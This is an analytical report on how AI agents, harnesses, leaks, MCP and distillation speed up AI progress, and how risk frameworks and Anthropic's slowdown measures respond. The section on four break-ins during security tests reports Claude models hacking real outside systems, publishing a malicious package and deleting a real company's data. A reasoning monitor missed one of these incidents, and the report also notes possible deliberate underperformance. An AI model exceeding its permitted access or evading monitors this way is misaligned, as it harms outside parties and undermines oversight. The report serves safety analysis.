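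Agents can also save compute by helping people choose better experiments, but that requires judging which ideas are worth testing. In the September report, high-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

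This limit may be loosening. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgment in November. They said the ideas they had examined behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

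### Without a public product

A company could use an agent for research without ever releasing it. Johnston and colleagues report that the median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. This work doesn't require outside customers, so the number of public users is a poor measure of how much agents are speeding up AI research.

Training in a harness doesn't require a public product either, since a company can build simulated sessions for its own staff. Public use would still help the company choose tasks that resemble what customers want, but its staff can supply some of them. The tasks in CursorBench, for example, came from sessions by Cursor's own engineers.

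Learning from live reactions would suffer much more. Cursor needs large batches of data because each reaction is a noisy signal. A few thousand employees would provide far fewer reactions than the public, and the employees would also ask for a narrower range of work. A model trained on their feedback might become very good at AI research but remain mediocre at bookkeeping.

Without sales, a company would depend entirely on investors, and agents are expensive even for internal use. Agent use that costs $2,400 a day per researcher at list prices adds up to about $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but it still has to get the chips. A public product like Claude Code may therefore speed up later models mostly by helping pay for research that its developer could, in principle, do entirely in private.

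## What other developers gain

A new agent can speed up research at competing companies as well as at the company that made it. This is one form of spillover, which is progress at other developers that results from one developer's research, products or published standards. Spillover raises the frontier if a competitor builds on what it learns and overtakes the leader. More often, it would help followers catch up. A product or standard can also widen use across the whole industry without changing what any company's systems can do.

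### Anthropic's policy on capabilities research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes capabilities research as work, such as improving reinforcement learning algorithms, that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish this research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

This statement gives a reason for withholding research, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. It does not commit Anthropic to avoiding stronger models or staying behind its competitors, and the same document argues that safety research needs models near the frontier.

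Two other passages come closer to covering products. In the first, Anthropic wanted to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In the second, Anthropic wanted to avoid a situation where safety research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies."

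Claude Code arguably counts as capabilities work under the 2023 definition, since a harness can help a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail. But Anthropic sells it as a product and keeps the source code closed, so the rule about publishing hardly applies. The passage on demonstrations is more relevant, because a successful agent shows competitors which tasks are possible and what customers will pay for. Anthropic published all of MCP, but a format for connecting tools contains little research on improving models. Anthropic could therefore release both without breaking its publication policy, even if both helped competitors.

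Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can do more to improve safety practices elsewhere, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." A leading company's products have this effect as well as its papers.

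### The Claude Code source exposure

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code to competitors. Companies usually scramble closed-source code before they distribute it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that can be used to recover the original code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

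The leak exposed the harness's code but not Claude's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, explains that a competitor could study how the harness tells the model to use other software and what limits it places on the model's behavior. Nolan also expected some developers to try to build open-source versions. The files also showed competitors some features that Anthropic may be planning.

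VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that thousands of developers analyzed the code within hours. Reading and copying are the best-documented uses. The 40,000 copies don't show how many people built anything with the code. No published test appears to compare a competitor's harness before and after the leak, so no competitor's score is known to have risen because of it.

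The exposure of the source code may well have had little effect on scores. Other developers' models can run inside the ordinary Claude Code product, as four did in the *SciWorkBench* experiments, so a company did not need the source code to find out whether Claude Code suited its model. METR also found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain agent loop. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had already revealed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

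Having the source code makes it easier to change the harness or move part of it into another product. On ProgramBench, the open-source harness OpenCode scored within a point of Claude Code when both ran Qwen3.7-Max. That could be a sign of copying if OpenCode was much further behind before the leak, but one score isn't enough to tell whether it was.

Nothing so far suggests that the leak improved what the most capable AI agents can do. It may have saved some developers behind the leaders months of design work, and any free versions of the harness would mainly have widened use.

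### Whether harness gains transfer

A copied harness helps a competitor only if it suits the competitor's model. If B(M, H) is again the score of model M in harness H, the competitor gains

B(its model, copied harness) − B(its model, its own harness)

This formula doesn't include the original developer's gain. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's model Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. We can't tell from these results what Claude or GPT would score in xAI's harness. In *SciWorkBench*, some models did much better in Claude Code than in Codex and others did much worse, so a company that replaced a harness like Codex with a copy of Claude Code could gain or lose a lot.

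Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a harness that has the model debug its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, replacing the general-purpose harness with one designed for web research helped some models and hurt others. The debugging harness may transfer better because almost any model can use an error message, whereas a research procedure has to fit how a model plans and searches.

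Individual parts can also transfer well. Zhang and colleagues report that WarpGrep, a subagent for searching code, raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models. Lin and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The harness their automated search developed with GPT-5.4 helped models from three other families about as much as it helped GPT-5.4, at least on the tasks used to develop it.

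Competitors could try some useful ideas after reading a one-sentence description, without seeing any code. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, which raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

The value of a leak therefore depends on how closely the developer has tuned the model and harness to each other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the two are closely matched, someone who steals only one gets much less than the full performance. A company can strengthen this protection by making the harness depend on services that outsiders can't use. But if a harness works well with any model, a single leak could improve many models at once.

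Gundlach and colleagues also think harnesses are more likely to hurt smaller companies than to help them. A good harness could let cheap models compete with expensive ones, but harnesses may improve expensive models more, and developers may use growing amounts of computing power to improve their harnesses. Tuning models and harnesses together would add to the advantage of companies that control both.

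A copied harness also becomes less useful over time. Zhang and colleagues cite a design for managed agents that keeps the harness separate from the model because a harness's assumptions go out of date quickly. A copy from March 2026 was designed for the Claude models of that time. But a competitor can now have a coding agent adapt the copy to its own model. Lin and colleagues' search took about 32 hours, so a poor initial fit may not protect the original developer for long.

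### MCP servers as training material

MCP gives other developers a large public supply of tools for training their models. Models learn to use tools partly from examples of complete runs. To produce those examples, someone has to invent the tasks, provide the tools and check the results. Each MCP server already describes its tools in a standard, machine-readable format.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used this supply to train its model Kimi K2, according to its 2025 technical report. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It gave different combinations of tools to thousands of simulated agents and wrote tasks for them, each with criteria for success. Language models played the users. A simulator produced the results of tool calls and sometimes made them fail, so the agents had to recover. Another model then judged each run,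 and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for training.

In this part of the training, the real MCP tools served mainly as realistic descriptions. If an agent called a calendar tool, for example, the simulator could invent the appointments without contacting any calendar. Moonshot also used real software environments, mostly for programming tasks.

Kimi K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, a test of tool use in customer-service conversations, but this score reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much the MCP tools added. MCP tools made up only about 13% of the tool collection, and Moonshot could presumably have generated more artificial ones.

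The Toucan dataset, which researchers at the University of Washington and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab released in 2025, relies more heavily on real servers. It contains 1.5 million runs that used tools on nearly 500 MCP servers. Language models wrote tasks to suit the tools, and other models attempted them by calling the servers. The researchers filtered out poor tasks and runs, then trained several versions of Qwen2.5 on the rest. The trained models beat some larger closed models on BFCL V3, a benchmark of tool calling.

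This is good evidence that practice on MCP tools can improve a model, but Qwen2.5 was well below the frontier, so the gain helped it catch up. The gain also came partly from the teacher models that produced the example runs, including Kimi K2. Isolating MCP's contribution would require training Qwen2.5 on the same number of runs from the same teachers, but with tools unrelated to MCP.

The number of public MCP tools has grown greatly since then, and even a tool that hardly anyone uses can provide useful practice. Every developer, including Anthropic, can use these tools, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap between companies. MCP saves each developer the work of finding tools and writing descriptions in a common format.

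### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives several examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies that are short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it in training.

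Distillation can also teach a model some of what a harness does. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems. A smaller model learned from these plans how to organize the agents. A competitor can therefore learn how to coordinate agents without seeing anyone's harness code.

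On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through intermediaries to avoid detection. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and concluded that it significantly shortens development and reduces training costs.

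Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

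The two sides disagree about how much distillation explains and whether it is legitimate. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers objected similarly in July when US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

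EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The amount of distilled text is a poor guide to its importance. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from an American model would have been less than 0.1% of that. But developers can use distilled answers late in training to teach particular skills, where a few thousand good examples may matter more than far more ordinary text.

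Distillation mainly helps trailing developers catch up. A student model that only imitates its teacher learns skills the teacher already has, and AsiaOne reports that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Distillation can still make low-priced AI systems more capable, because the student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. A student that learns from several teachers might also combine their strengths. According to the US agencies, the Chinese companies tried to extract the best capabilities of each American model.

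Developers in the leading country can also benefit from what followers gain. Hsiao reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started as Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 learned some of its skills from Claude, as the US accusations would suggest, Composer 2 may contain skills that passed from one US developer to another through a Chinese one.

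This kind of spillover depends directly on deployment. A company that sells a model to millions of people can restrict how they use its outputs, but it can't keep those outputs secret. Agents may reveal more than chatbots, since a record of an agent's run also shows which tools it chose and how it responded to errors.

### Separating spillover from shared adoption

Competitors often adopt the same product or standard, as OpenAI did when it added MCP support to ChatGPT. The steep rise in ChatGPT's MCP tool calls during 2026 is evidence of shared adoption, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models became better at anything. Showing capability spillover requires evidence that another developer's systems could do some task sooner because of what that developer borrowed.

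The best evidence of what a developer gains by copying a competitor's harness would come from testing the developer's model in its old harness and in the copied one, with the same budget and on tasks that neither harness had influenced. For borrowed training data, the best evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the data and one without. Developers can run both tests, but they have little reason to publish a result that credits a competitor.

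Outsiders can estimate how much leaked material helps by comparing companies that had different access to it. Suppose two companies' agents each solve 50% of a set of tasks in March. By June, one company has studied a leaked harness and its agent solves 62%, while the other hasn't seen the code and its agent solves 60%. If the two would otherwise have improved at the same rate, the leak explains about 2 of the first company's 12 percentage points of improvement. Someone who looked only at the first company might credit the leak with all 12.

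Simultaneous progress is much weaker evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Rapid copying could explain such small gaps, but so could companies working independently while reading the same papers, buying similar chips and training on similar tasks. Even if one company always releases a feature first, the others may have started work on it before they saw the product.

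A small gap also doesn't show how much time copying saved the followers, since that depends on when they would have built the same thing anyway. Even a two-month saving could matter when the leaders are only a few months apart.

Restrictions on distillation could provide a better test. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, companies that depend heavily on distillation should fall further behind once they lose access, while those that don't should keep pace. But Washington also tightened chip restrictions in November 2026, so a slowdown at Chinese companies could come from fewer chips, fewer outputs from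 American models to train on, or both.

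## How each kind of acceleration changes risk

Deployment acceleration increases the frequency of harms that agents can already cause, while capability acceleration can make a new kind of harm possible. When accidents are frequent, a company can learn from each one and respond by tightening permissions or improving monitoring. But the first case of a new kind of harm may be so severe that learning from it comes too late.

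### Exposure and new kinds of harm

Suppose that one agent session in a million causes a serious incident, such as deleting a customer's records. If people run 10 million sessions a year, the expected number of incidents is 10. At 100 million sessions, it is 100, even though the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. In general,

expected harm = N × (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …)

where N is the number of sessions, each p is the chance per session of one kind of harm, and each h is the damage it does. Deployment acceleration raises N. Capability acceleration can raise an existing p or add a new term for a harm that used to be impossible. It can also lower a p, because a better agent may make fewer mistakes.

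The table extends the example, again with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Sessions | Incidents per million sessions | Expected incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 10 |
| Ten times the use | 100 million | 1 | 100 |
| Ten times the use, with a more reliable agent | 100 million | 0.2 | 20 |
| Same use, with a new kind of harm | 10 million | 1 old, 0.01 new | 10 old, 0.1 new |

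If each new incident does as much damage as 1,000 old ones, even an expected 0.1 new incidents adds as much expected harm as 100 old incidents. This is slightly more than a tenfold increase in use adds.

The expected number of incidents also doesn't show whether they would happen together. Millions of sessions may run the same model in the same harness, so one faulty update could affect many of them at the same time. A 1% chance that 1,000 sessions go wrong on the same day gives an expected count of 10, the same as ten unrelated accidents, but a company prepared for ten separate accidents could be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once.

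New sessions may also be riskier than old ones. Stein found that action tools grew to 65% of downloads, which suggests that more agents can now change things outside themselves. If so, the risk per session (p) rises along with the number of sessions (N).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that customers' use of its models is less likely to lead to catastrophe than Anthropic's own internal use. This claim covers the kinds of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developer intended, that Anthropic knows about or expects only in particular situations. An agent inside an AI company may work near training systems and model weights, which a customer's agent normally can't reach. Counting customers therefore leaves out the internal use that Anthropic considers riskier.

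### Defenders and early warning

Wider use can also reduce risk. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. In computer security, the same skill at finding flaws in a program helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them.

Who benefits from a new model depends partly on when each side gets it. Suppose the model lets an intruder find and exploit a flaw in 5 days, and lets the system's owner find and repair it in 20. If both get the model on the same day, the owner is vulnerable for 15 days. If the owner gets it a month earlier, the owner can repair the flaw before the intruder starts. Giving defenders early access also speeds deployment, but in this case it lowers the risk.

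Anthropic's search for its own security incidents is an example of using agents defensively. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model runs for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. At a minute per record, the review would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 working years. But an earlier search, also by an agent, had missed a set of runs that included a break-in.

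Smaller accidents can warn people before a larger one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not predict the 2026 incidents, and it has since added an exercise that reproduces one of the conditions behind them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer routinely gives models internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Lawmakers have also responded, and on September 30 METR's president testified at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

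A warning is less useful if it comes late. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find the records until August. New models can come out within months of each other, so a company could train and release several before it learned what an earlier one had done. Warnings also help most with harms that start small. If the first case of a new harm is irreversible, wide deployment gives no chance to practice responding to it.

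### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and a fourth by September. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in released products.

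Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, and downloaded and deleted some of its data. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognized that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

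Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later concluded instead that this reasoning was biased toward finishing the task, since the models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also called their behavior reckless, but found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to hide what had happened.

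CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had also escaped internal test environments, in some cases hacking into real systems while pursuing an objective. Painter's Senate testimony dealt partly with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic built a test inspired by parts of that attack to see how its own models would behave.

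### How much was skill and how much was access

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. A model with no hacking skill would also have done no damage, even with internet access. Since removing either the access or the skill would have prevented the harm, it makes little sense to attribute 60% of an incident to access and 40% to skill.

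The testers expected the models to attack systems, because that was the exercise, but not systems that belonged to other people. The incidents are therefore mainly evidence of how unplanned access turns an existing skill into real harm. They don't show that the models had acquired a new ability.

Skill still affected how far the harm spread. Mythos 5 began with one open connection and used it to get an account, then access to outside systems, and then access to a database. A less capable agent with the same connection might have stopped at the first obstacle. A skilled agent may be able to extend the access people give it, so a skill that seems safe in an isolated test can become more dangerous when a product connects the agent to other services.

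A third factor was how the models behaved once they had both skill and access. Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and tested several models in them. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models probably had the skill to take it. But they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test is uncertain evidence of what they would do on real systems.

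Anthropic replayed parts of the original runs with altered evidence. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, but Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clear instructions about what an agent may access could therefore have reduced the harm more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

In AISI's own test of Mythos 5, the testers connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Deliberate internet access can therefore be as dangerous as accidental access if nobody limits what the agent may do with it.

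None of these figures gives the incident rate for ordinary use. Four incidents among 481 million records is about one in 120 million, or one in 2.3 million among the 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. AISI's rate was about one run in five, but it covered a broader category of behavior in a test that asked the model to hack. Multiplying a rate by the number of sessions, as in the earlier example, is valid only if the rate comes from similar work with similar access.

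Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. Its products also have protections that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters against hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

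### What risk frameworks test

If skill and access combine in this way, a risk assessment should cover the model, its harness and the systems it can reach. Three documents show how far the rules meet this standard: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

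All three documents call for tests with a capable harness. Anthropic's 2025 policy accounts for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for the best scaffolds then available and treats the result as a lower limit because methods keep improving. The Code, published in July 2025, says developers should match their tests to the methods of likely attackers and the tools the model will have in normal use.

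These requirements are hard to meet because no one can be sure of having found the best harness. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own harnesses, which suggests that a general-purpose harness can be good enough for some tests. But two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a tester who used the weaker setup would have badly underestimated the model.

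The documents differ more on what happens when a harness improves after the test. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because Anthropic had no precise way to measure these improvements. Under such a rule, a much better harness that appeared in the first month could be used for five months before prompting a new assessment, unless the company chose to act earlier.

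Anthropic has since changed its policy and now publishes risk reports that cover several models at once. The August 2026 report revises the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. It also covers monitoring, the isolation of test environments and the review before internal deployment, so it considers some of the conditions in which models run as well as their test scores.

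OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with agents more directly. It covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model also requires a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A major new harness or tool connection could qualify, but OpenAI has to judge whether the change is significant.

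The Code is the most explicit in treating access as a reason to reassess. Developers run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, which may depend on user access or affordances as well as training compute. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if the model's use changes materially, or if new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what it can do. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months.

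Only the European rules explicitly take the number of users into account. The Code lists the number of business customers and end users among the sources of risk, along with tool access and the level of human oversight. The AI Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. That effect is one of the criteria for deciding whether the stricter rules for systemic risk apply to the model.

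The two companies' frameworks instead define their main thresholds by what a model could enable someone to do. This works for new kinds of harm, which a single user may be enough to cause. It works less well for common accidents, because going from 10 million sessions to 100 million can produce ten times as many accidents without the model crossing any threshold. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for scale, since a harm can count as new if nobody could previously cause it at the same scale or cost.

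Outside developers pose a problem for all three. A programmer may publish a better harness for an existing model, or a company may use MCP to connect an agent to its payment system, without the model's developer knowing. The developer can watch for such changes, and the Code requires an update if outside developments undermine an earlier assessment. But the developer can't test every combination, and can't withdraw the model once it has released the weights.

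### The safety buffer

One way to prepare for unknown harnesses is to leave room for them. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, meaning that a developer keeps a model far enough below a dangerous level of capability that later improvements won't push it over. If L is the training compute at which a bare model would become dangerous, and g is the compute-equivalent gain expected from better harnesses and other techniques before the next assessment, then

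largest safe training compute = L / g

If L is 100 units and g is 5, the developer should stop training at 20 units. If a new harness instead raises g to 10, the system will perform like a bare model trained with 200 units, which is twice the limit.

The buffer has to grow with the time between assessments. As a hypothetical example, if better harnesses and prompts multiplied effective compute by 1.5 every month, they would multiply it by about 3.4 over three months and 11.4 over six. A six-month interval may therefore need more than twice the buffer of a three-month one. For a model with public weights, the buffer would have to cover every improvement that anyone might make while people still use the model.

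An average gain is also a poor guide, because many techniques, like Toolformer's tools, help with only some tasks. A developer therefore needs an estimate for the dangerous task itself. The formula doesn't work for tasks that require a tool, so for those tasks the buffer has to take another form, such as a success rate well below the level that would cause concern.

The European Code has a broader version of the same idea. It requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after an assessment and for the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. The Code doesn't set a number for this margin. That is reasonable because nobody can estimate these gains well, but without a number, it is hard to challenge a margin that is too small.

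An early warning threshold gives a company time to prepare only if the company notices when a model crosses it, which can be hard to test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

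### When safety depends on limited ability

METR's October review shows why these measurements matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

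A better harness can invalidate a safety argument based on an agent's limited ability. Suppose a harmful plan would require an agent to succeed at a certain task at least half the time, and testers measure a success rate of 20%. If a new harness raises the rate to 55%, the argument fails, even though the model's weights and goals have not changed. The new harness would matter less to an argument based on strong safeguards, as long as the safeguards still worked against the more capable system.

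Anthropic's report recognizes part of this problem. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. The first limitation it lists is that Anthropic may be underestimating these capabilities, for example because the test harness is poor or a model deliberately underperforms.

METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions stayed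 the same.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Nothing in the October review suggests that a particular harness has made Anthropic's models dangerous. But an argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be checked again whenever the harness or the model changes, and each check is becoming less certain.

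### Amodei's three measures

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several measures to slow Anthropic down. Three of them affect different points between training a model and using it.

| Measure | What it delays | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | The next model | Use of existing models and work on their harnesses |
| General release paused | Public use of new models | Internal use of those models |
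| 14-day wait | Use of a new model for capabilities research | Safety research and research with older models |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is aimed at capability. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

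The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland points out that research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic can use any better methods it finds in the delayed training run and recover much of the lost time. He thinks the model behind the estimate somewhat underestimates the effect.

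Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. Both views can be right, because the delay may erase much of Anthropic's commercial lead while barely changing when some company builds a dangerous system. Its main benefit would then be the security work, especially if that work makes a model Anthropic will train anyway harder to steal. As with the days in Christiano's timing argument, the value of the extra weeks depends on what people do with them.

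Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much a company has given up. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Outside evaluators could help answer this. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'.

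The release pause instead slows deployment. Anthropic found that its classifiers for detecting attempted misuse did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable systems, so it stopped the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers improve. The pause keeps the public from using those models and temporarily keeps competitors from training on their outputs. But it also delays access for defenders, unless Anthropic gives them the models separately.

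The pause in public release does not remove the models' abilities, and staff may still use them for research. Anthropic has separately limited internal use of at least one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. If most of the danger comes from internal use, as the August risk report suggests for some kinds of misalignment, such limits may matter more than the pause.

The 14-day wait delays the use of a new model inside a company to build stronger ones. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve later models. It can still use the model for safety research, which gives that work a short head start. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the industry start with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend.

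Lifland considers this a more effective way to slow progress than the training delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait assume a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

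Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a two-week wait per model generation far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that people can no longer control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to cause a catastrophe should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

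Neither calculation deals with harnesses. As Anthropic describes the rule, the wait begins after it trains a new model that advances the frontier. A better harness for a model whose 14 days are over would not start another wait, even if it sped up research as much as a new model would. Anthropic could close this gap by applying the rule to combinations of model and harness, but it would then have to decide how large an improvement should start a new wait.

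Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would not depend on that decision. It would restrict large experiments whether they served a new model or a new harness. But it would do less to slow harness development, which needs relatively little compute, as Lin and colleagues' 32-hour search suggests.
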